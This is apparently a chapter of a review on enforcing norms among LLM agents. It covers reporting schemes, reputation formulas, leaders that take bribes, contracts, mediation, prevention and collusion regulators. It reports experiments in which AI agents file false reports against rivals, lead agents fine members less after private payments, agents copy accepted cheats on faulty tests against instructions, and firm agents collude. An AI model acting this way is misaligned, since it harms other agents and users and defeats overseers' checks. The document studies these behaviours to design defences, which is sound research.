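In the public goods games above, the agents or the program could see how much everyone had contributed, so nobody could falsely accuse a contributor of free-riding. The operator of a large platform cannot watch every agent and may have to rely on agents to report one another. An agent can then harm a rival with a false report. If the operator appoints an agent to impose penalties, others can try to bribe it not to penalize them.

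### Reporting the competition

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested reporting schemes in three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents write posts to promote a product. Each of 64 simulated users can vote for one post, and each vote earns its author a point. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory content.
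- In the chatbot competition, 16 to 64 agents meet in pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner earns a point. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 a round. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Agents could report one another in any round, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing from then on.

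Half of the agents were misaligned. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt created these by fine-tuning a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, and created the other half by fine-tuning it on good advice and secure code. In three other versions, they prompted the misaligned agents to win at any cost. In one of these prompts they also hinted that the agents could use enforcement to get rid of competitors, and in another they told the agents to do so.

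Under the simplest scheme, any report removed its target. The fine-tuned misaligned agents broke the norms more often than the others, and in marketing and the chatbot competition they also filed many false reports. Neither their training data nor their instructions had suggested this. In both environments, compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. Agents based on GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern.

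In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports, and automatic removal worked much better. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. Marketing agents compete for at most 64 votes a round, so removing half of a group of 16 raises the average from four votes to eight, even if the removed agents broke no rule. In the fishery, an agent gains most when overfishers are removed. Agents with the "win at any cost" prompt were less selective about whom they reported, and their false reports emptied the fishery within three rounds.

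### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared automatic removal with four alternatives:

1. **Automatic removal.** Every report removes its target.
2. **Checked reports.** A small language model reads the target's recent actions and the reporter's reason, and the platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round.
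3. **Removal of mistaken reporters.** The platform also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report.
4. **Reputation-weighted reports.** Each report adds the reporter's reputation, a number between 0 and 1, to the target's suspicion score. The platform checks the target only when the score reaches 2/3. It then updates the reporters' reputations and resets the score.
5. **Escalating penalties.** This scheme works like the fourth, but each false report costs the reporter more than the one before.

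The last two schemes calculate reputation as

(α + v) / (α + β + v + φ),

where v is the number of valid reports and φ is the penalty for false ones. The starting values are α = 2 and β = 1, so a newcomer has a reputation of 2/3 and can trigger a check alone. Under the symmetric rule of the fourth scheme, φ equals f, the number of false reports. Under the escalating rule, the first false report adds k to the penalty, the second 2k and the third 3k, so φ = k × f(f + 1)/2. Ye and Steinhardt set k to 3.

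An agent with 4 valid and 2 false reports has a reputation of 6/9 = 0.667 under the symmetric rule. Under the escalating rule, its penalty is 3 + 6 = 9 and its reputation is 6/16 = 0.375. After 40 valid and 20 false reports, its reputation is still 42/63 = 0.667 under the symmetric rule, but falls to 42/673 = 0.062 under the escalating rule.

An agent can keep its standing under the symmetric rule by filing two valid reports for every false one, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. With a constant penalty of 3 per false report, the agent needs more valid reports for each false one, but laundering is still possible. If an agent files 300 reports, with the valid ones first, and never lets its reputation fall below 2/3, it can include 100 false reports under the symmetric rule, 42 under the constant penalty and 9 under the escalating penalty.

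Reputation also limits the damage when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose an agent falsely reports the same rival in all 15 rounds, nobody else reports that rival, and each check has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly confirming the accusation. If the platform checks every report, the rival has a 79 per cent chance of being removed. Under the escalating rule, the reporter's influence shrinks so quickly that the platform makes at most four checks, and the chance falls to 34 per cent.

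### How the schemes performed

For each scheme, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the rounds. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would produce. A score of 1 is therefore no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

| Environment | Misaligned agents | Automatic | Checked | Mistaken reporters removed | Reputation | Escalating |
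|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Abuse hinted at | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
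| Chatbot | Abuse hinted at | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery | Abuse hinted at | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Checking reports did better than automatic removal in 11 of the 12 settings and tied in the other. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 settings, and in eight settings they required less checking than the scheme that checks everything. Small differences in the table mean little, because the escalating rule scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 when Ye and Steinhardt reran the first setting with half as many simulations.

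### Why harshness towards mistakes backfires

Removing agents whose reports were rejected produced some of the best scores in the table and also the worst, 0.72. It worked well when the misaligned agents flooded the platform with false reports, because those reports got them removed. When abuse was less blatant, more of the rejected reports were honest mistakes or correct reports that the checker wrongly rejected, and the scheme removed the honest agents who had filed them.

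Such a rule might also discourage honest reporting. An agent that is right nine times out of ten would run a 10 per cent risk of removal with each report, which gives it a reason to leave reporting to others (second-order free-riding). The experiment could not reveal this effect, because the standard instructions told agents only that a report might get its target banned.

The reputation schemes avoid this problem by reducing a mistaken reporter's influence instead of removing the reporter. But under the escalating rule, mistakes count forever. An agent whose reports are 95 per cent accurate has a reputation of 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000, so the rule would eventually silence a platform's most active honest reporters. Fifteen rounds were probably too few for this to matter. A designer could let old mistakes expire, as forgiving rules do in repeated games.

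European law treats people who submit unfounded reports in a similar way. Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend the processing of notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must give a warning first, and the suspension lasts only for "a reasonable period of time".

Ye and Steinhardt suggest paying small bonuses for accurate reports, but experiments with people give a reason for caution. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), one participant decided whether to share 20 dollars equally with another, and a third could then take money from the first. Punishers paid a bonus for punishing penalised 72 per cent of selfish choices, compared with 51 per cent for unpaid punishers. They also penalised 23 per cent of fair choices, compared with 8 per cent.

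Sharing reduced the risk of a penalty by 49 percentage points with paid punishers and by 43 with unpaid ones. Yet people shared less when punishers were paid, and the drop began before they had experienced any punishment. Alam and Rai conclude that payment made the punishers' motives unclear. The drop disappeared when the rules allowed punishment only for selfish choices, which suggests that a platform should pay bonuses only for verified reports. Nobody has tested whether AI agents share this suspicion of paid punishers.

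### What the reporting experiment leaves out

Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents each scheme removed, but not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents comply, so the scores are not evidence of deterrence. The agents could hardly have learned from the reputation penalties, because they saw which agents were banned but not who had reported whom or whose reports had failed.

The population was also fixed. On an open platform, an agent with a reputation of 0.062 could rejoin as a newcomer with 0.667, so the scheme would need an entry fee or lasting identities. The theory covers a single reporter that mixes valid and false reports at a constant rate. It does not cover groups that coordinate their accusations or agents that adapt to their current reputation. The tests did not include attempts to mislead the checker.

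The labels for which agents had really broken a norm are imperfect too. They came from a language model and matched those of a more expensive judge for 81 to 89 per cent of agents. They also counted a misaligned agent as compliant if it left before its first violation, which may make early removals look worse than they were.

### Leaders who accept payments

Giving one agent the power to punish avoids false reports by competitors, but that agent may have interests of its own. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 public goods games with groups of five agents, all based on either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent received 10 points a round for 15 rounds. Each point contributed to the shared pot returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every member, depending on the game. A permanent leader saw all the contributions and could fine the others.

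In some games, members could also offer the leader points with a private note. The leader could accept the points and still fine the member, so any leniency was the leader's choice. All leaders had the goal of maximising their own earnings. Some were also responsible for the group's earnings, and others had instructions to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders gave smaller fines to members who offered them payments. When leaders had only their own earnings to consider, their fines for free-riding averaged 7.7 points for members who offered nothing and 1.8 points for those who offered a payment. Contributing all 10 points costs a member a net 3 to 7 points, depending on the return from the pot, so an average fine of 7.7 is enough to deter free-riding in every case. But a free-rider who pays the leader 1 point and a fine of 1.8 loses only 2.8 points, which is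 less than contributing would cost at any rate of return.

Leaders instructed to put the group first still showed favouritism. They fined free-riders 2.3 points without an offer of payment and 0.7 with one. Even without an offer, their fines were on average too low to deter free-riding.

Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered payments, but their leaders had trouble setting fines at a useful level. A fine destroys points, while each point contributed to the pot adds between 0.5 and 2.5 points to the group's total. At the lowest return, a one-point fine benefits the group only if it raises contributions by more than two points. Groups whose leaders pursued only their own earnings paid higher fines once payments were possible, but contributed less.

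### When disclosure makes corruption worse

Baltaji and Varshney then tested disclosure as a remedy. In half of the games, everyone could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. They also gave some groups a scripted member that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point in every round. The table gives the group's average earnings per round. A group with no contributions and no fines would earn 50.

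| Model and leader's goal | Payments possible, hidden | Payments possible, disclosed | With paying free-rider, hidden | With paying free-rider, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, own and group earnings | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Luna, group first | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Haiku, own and group earnings | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
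| Haiku, group first | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

Without the scripted member, disclosure had a statistically significant effect in only two rows. It lowered earnings for Luna leaders who pursued their own earnings and raised them for Haiku leaders who put the group first. With the scripted member, disclosure lowered earnings in every row, and the drop was statistically significant in all but one.

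Members of Luna groups appear to have imitated what they saw. When disclosure revealed a free-rider paying the leader, members' average offers rose at least ninefold, though from a very low level, and their contributions fell by about half under two of the three kinds of leader. Members of Haiku groups did not start paying the leader, but they contributed less under two kinds of leader. Fining the scripted member was wasteful because its behaviour never changed.

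Disclosure had better effects in Seyedin and colleagues' experiments with managers. Three of the six models broke promises to contribute in 2 to 4.3 per cent of cases when punishment was anonymous, but never when everyone could see the punishments and the manager's reasons. Qwen Plus broke about 21 per cent of its promises either way. The studies measured different things, and Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials of each version. Still, both sets of results would make sense if seeing violators punished strengthens a norm and seeing them escape punishment weakens it. Baltaji and Varshney disclosed everything at once, so they could not tell whether members were responding to other members or to the leader.

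Seyedin and colleagues also tested two common safeguards against corrupt leaders, salaries and elections. Paying the manager a salary did not reduce corruption. Three models that had never offered private deals began to do so, typically trading favours for votes, and GPT-4o was the only model that never offered any. Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups of identical models kept their first elected manager every time, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48 elections, partly because the opposition split its votes.

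### Objecting without the power to punish

Agents that notice misconduct can warn other agents even if they cannot impose a penalty and have no trustworthy leader to tell. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured the effect of such warnings among agents that solve programming problems. One test for each problem was faulty, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating to pass and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

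Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. In the main experiments, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

The effect of a warning depended on whether the system had already accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record carried no verdict, compared with 82 per cent if it showed the cheat as accepted. Two warnings worked better than one in another test without verdicts, where 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

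Official action deterred cheating less than one might expect. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. They had seen a method that worked in the record, so Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from view would reduce cheating.

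In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers led by Davide Paglieri described a related case in a swarm of AI agents doing research. According to Vaid, agents reported a cheat to the rest of the swarm but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Baltaji and Varshney note that the swarm's open channels helped the cheating spread but also let honest agents detect it and organise resistance. Vaid's results suggest the objectors may have spoken up too late, after the system had accepted the cheat.

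All the warnings in Vaid's experiments were true. An agent that trusts every warning would be as easy to mislead as a platform that acts on every report, so a system that gives objectors more influence also needs to track how often they are right.

### Signs of abuse

An operator cannot judge a reporting scheme by the number of reports or removals, since both rise when agents abuse it. Closer checks on a random sample of agents, including some that nobody has reported, give a baseline for comparison. Several patterns then point to abuse:

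- Compliant agents leave the platform about as fast as violators do.
- An agent's reports fall mainly on its closest competitors, especially those that have recently overtaken it, and checks reject many of them.
- A reporter with a long record of easy, valid reports begins to file false ones, or keeps its share of false reports just below the level that would cost it influence.
- Agents threaten in private messages to report others, or ask third parties to do it for them.
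- A leader fines members differently for the same contribution, and the lighter fines go to members who have offered it something.
- Members who escape a fine after paying the leader continue to free-ride in the next round.
- Fines rise while contributions stay flat or fall. This can happen without any corruption, if the leader is punishing more than the group gains from it.

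## Punishment compared with contracts, mediation and prevention

Punishment works less well when punishers are reluctant, reports are false or leaders are corrupt, so a designer should consider whether to rely on it at all. The main alternatives are contracts, mediation, partner exclusion and prevention. Each requires more from the platform than simple retaliation between two agents does.

### What each alternative requires

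A contract transfers points between players according to what they do. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who cooperates receives 3 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still earns 3. A player who defects against a cooperator now earns 5 − 3 = 2, and a player who cooperates with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3. Cooperating therefore earns 3 whatever the other does, while defecting earns 2 or 1. Any payment above 2 points would make cooperation the better choice. The platform has to observe the actions the contract covers and collect the payments, and the agents need something of value to transfer.

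A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates earns 3 by delegating too, and at most 1 by refusing. The mediator carries out the threat in the plan, so the victim does not have to. The platform has to run the mediator, and the agents have to trust it to follow its plan.

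In partner exclusion, agents stop dealing with a defector and find someone else. The excluding agent loses little if other partners are just as good. Exclusion requires a choice of partners, and either lasting identities or an entry fee to deter defectors from returning under new identities (whitewashing).

Prevention, which norm researchers call regimentation, makes violations impossible. To prevent a violation, the platform has to recognise it before it happens and control the point at which the action takes effect. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that prevention is not always feasible and rules out justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) adds that prevention may limit agents' autonomy, whereas sanctions leave them free to break a norm and face the consequences.

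### Six models under the same mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) compared contracts and mediation with repetition and two forms of reputation. The researchers instructed six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers tested every combination of models three times.

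Under repetition, agents kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent games. In a richer version, they also saw the games of that partner's earlier partners. For contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, the group voted on the proposals, and each agent then decided whether to accept the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator.

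Tewolde's theorem shows that these mechanisms can sustain cooperation, though it does not cover the simpler form of reputation. Its proofs all adapt grim trigger. But universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem does not show which one will work best in practice.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average with all models equally common | Average after selection |
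|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 0.227 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. With a mechanism, selection favoured models that could use it to cooperate. The models did not learn, so the change came entirely from which models remained.

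After selection, repetition did almost as well as contracts. Contracts therefore had a large advantage only in the mixed population, which included models that handled repeated games badly. If a platform's agents all understand retaliation, repeated dealings, which need no central authority, may be enough.

Contracts initially did better than mediation because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the chosen mediator, whereas agents usually accepted the winning contract. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. But contracts can divide the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than full cooperation would normally yield, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

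Reputation produced poor results even though models punished defection. They defected in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. An agent therefore had little to gain from a good record. Tewolde cautions that the experiment compared particular implementations, and that other designs of the same mechanisms might rank differently.

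### A marketplace where contracts did worse

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reported a different ranking in July 2026. Ng and Shen simulated a market of 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it produced and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. Agents therefore had to barter, but an agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own.

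Each version of the market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four agents programmed to cheat after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The table gives the total utility of an average honest agent.

| Mechanism | How it worked | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides delegated, the mediator guaranteed delivery | 1,556 |
| Partner exclusion | Agents could cut links with partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
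| Regulator | Warnings, then rising fines, then suspension | 1,288 |
| Communication alone | Private and public messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed terms, with a 6-point penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | A score based on past trades | 1,105 |
| Court | Agents paid 1 point to file a complaint | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents paid 1 point to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

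Even with communication alone, agents remembered how often each partner had defected and could refuse to trade with it, so the market already had informal punishment. The low score for costly sanctions suggests that formal peer punishment may add nothing useful to such a market. It does not suggest that the market would do as well without any retaliation.

Second-order free-riding, which Ng and Shen blame for the failure of sanctions, cannot be the whole explanation. If agents had simply ignored the option to sanction, they should have earned about as much as those with communication alone. But in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived, agents that could sanction earned 189 points, compared with 318 for those with communication alone. Honest agents may have lost points by sanctioning one another, or the threat of sanctions may have disrupted trade.

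Each version ran only once, so small differences in the table mean little. When Ng and Shen ran the mediated market against six versions of a more sophisticated attacker, honest agents' totals varied from 1,350 to 1,773, and the highest total came under an attack meant to harm them. Contracts fell 79 points short of communication alone, a much smaller difference. The 871-point gap between mediation and costly sanctions is much harder to attribute to chance.

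### Why the two studies disagree on contracts

In CoopEval, agents without a mechanism met once and nearly always defected, so contracts could provide almost all the gains from cooperation. In the marketplace, memory and repeated trade already gave agents a reason to deliver, so an honest pair gained little from signing a contract.

Contracts were also easier to use in CoopEval. One vote settled the terms for a game with a few possible actions, and payments were automatic. Marketplace agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange. Of 4,817 contracts, they rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They breached 708 of the 3,330 that came due, despite the penalty.

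Ng and Shen blame this friction for the low number of trades with contracts, 2,717 compared with 12,563 under communication alone. But agents with contracts still earned 93 per cent as much, so many of the missing trades cannot have been worth much.

A third experiment suggests that the form of a contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board where each square required a red or blue chip. Each player started with chips of only one colour. The players could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but could later break these promises. Some also negotiated a contract before they started.

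Pairs earned an average of 89 per cent of the maximum joint reward when code enforced their contract, and 77 per cent without a contract. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79 per cent of games with a code-enforced contract, 61 per cent without a contract, and 46 per cent when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each move.

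Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, although each player needed two chips from the other. The players still had to trade for the rest, but those with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many trades. They usually cited the contract when they declined to trade. An incomplete contract can therefore crowd out the informal cooperation it was supposed to support. Wyse and colleagues add that even precise contracts may work less well when agents cannot foresee every outcome.

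### Prevention in a simulated town

A platform can prevent some harms without negotiation by refusing the harmful action. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared prevention with punishment in four pre-registered studies, fixing their hypotheses and methods in writing before the main runs. The researchers, from the company CoordX, designed the protocol and rule-checking system they tested. Every agent used the same Grok model.

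Ten agents lived in a simulated town, where they could work, talk, vote and commit four kinds of crime: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Under prevention, the system blocked all four. Across the first two studies, the eight runs that used this rule had no crimes, while five runs of the second study without enforcement produced 191. Because the system blocked every attempt, the absence of crime is not evidence that the agents became more peaceful.

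In a version that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching. A prevention system must therefore also cover likely substitutes for a forbidden action. It cannot stop harm that agents do through permitted actions, such as misleading messages. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how much useful activity their system might prevent.

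Other versions allowed crimes and let agents report them. In the third study, agents could file reports from anywhere. Witness evidence proved 42 per cent of reports, and a signed record of every action proved 92 per cent. There were 154 crimes with witness evidence and 118 with the signed record, but the main offender, Anchor, hardly changed. It committed 86 per cent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

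The sanctions were probably too weak to deter an agent that weighed gains against penalties. Intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven report carried a 210-point penalty, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report was proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points. The penalty for a proven report would have had to be more than 240 points with the signed record, or about 500 with witnesses, to outweigh the gain.

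A larger penalty might still have failed with Anchor, which was instructed in its profile to create conflict and treated reports as more conflict. In the second study, removing the effects of influence had not clearly reduced crime either. The experiment therefore tests punishment mainly against one agent with an unusual goal. Prevention has an advantage against such an agent because it works whatever the agent wants. Punishment also put the agents that filed reports at risk, and they became victims of 32 further crimes in the third study.

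### Who controls the prevention system

A prevention system is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it. In the fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the platform. No crimes occurred when the host was honest, but its own agents committed 71 crimes when it cheated. The cheating host upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, but upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents.

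The alternative was a shared record. An action took effect only if both other organisations approved it, and a report needed proof from an organisation other than the accused's. The same attempts at cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions.

With an honest host, the two systems prevented crime equally well, so the shared record is worth its extra complexity only if participants may not be able to trust the host. The test covered only three scripted forms of cheating by one organisation. It did not cover two organisations that conspire or one that refuses valid actions by its competitors, and the agents could not attack the software.

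### Escalating penalties against collusion

Contracts and mediation help agents reach an outcome that they all prefer, but their cooperation can harm others. For example, competing sellers could use a contract or mediator to keep prices high. Tewolde therefore argues that evaluations should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. When cooperation harms others, punishment by an outside regulator has a clear advantage over contracts and mediation.

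*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of punishment in a market where two firms, run by language models, chose how much of each of two products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each dominated one product. Prevention would be difficult here because no single production decision is a violation, and collusion appears only in the pattern over several rounds.

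An automated regulator watched the public market data and applied published rules. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profits for the round (at least $200), and could finally suspend it. Firms could return to good standing if the market became more competitive. As with imperfect audits, the expected penalty must at least match the gain from colluding.

The researchers ran each version 90 times, with three models and every pairing of them. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

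| Rules | Average level of collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 3.0 | 44% |
| Escalating penalties | 1.8 | 6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and one model colluded more under it. The regulator reduced collusion for every model and pairing, but it had to keep intervening. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

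Firms could have looked competitive while coordinating in less visible ways, because the regulator detected collusion partly from the same measures that the researchers used to grade the result. The regular notices telling firms their status and how to recover it may also account for some of the improvement, but no version tested these notices without fines. Ng and Shen adapted this regulator for their marketplace, where it did only 7 per cent better than communication alone.

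### When to rely on punishment

Punishment is most justified for harms that the platform can detect afterwards but cannot block or settle by agreement in advance. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that making all violations impossible is often difficult or infeasible. An action may be harmful only in certain circumstances, or may have too many legitimate uses to forbid.

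Suppose agents use a tool 1,000 times, and 990 of those uses are worth 2 points each. If the other ten each do 50 points of harm, blocking the tool prevents a loss of 500 points but gives up 1,980, so punishing misuse is better than a complete block. If each misuse does 500 points of harm, blocking prevents a loss of 5,000 points and is the better choice unless punishment can deter most of the misuse.

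Punishment is also useful where no trusted authority exists. Two agents that meet repeatedly can retaliate without a court, a payment system or a mediator. The other mechanisms often also include some punishment. Contracts may need penalties for breach, and a mediator may defect against agents that refuse to delegate. Ng and Shen tested each mechanism separately, so their results do not show which combinations would work best.

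| Conditions | Mechanism to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same agents meet often and can see each other's moves | Limited retaliation | Mistakes can trigger needless punishment |
| The agents can foresee the important outcomes and transfer payments | Contracts enforced by code | Drafting may cost too much, and terms may be unequal |
| A trusted third party can carry out both sides of a deal | Mediation | The mediator may be dishonest |
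| Agents have many possible partners and lasting identities | Partner exclusion | Defectors may return under new names |
| The platform can recognise a serious harm before it happens | Prevention | The rule may block useful actions or miss substitutes |
| Harm appears only in a pattern of behaviour, or falls on outsiders | Escalating penalties from a regulator | Agents may learn to avoid detection |
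| Members must police a group themselves | Peer punishment that repays justified punishers | Agents may punish for profit or file false reports |
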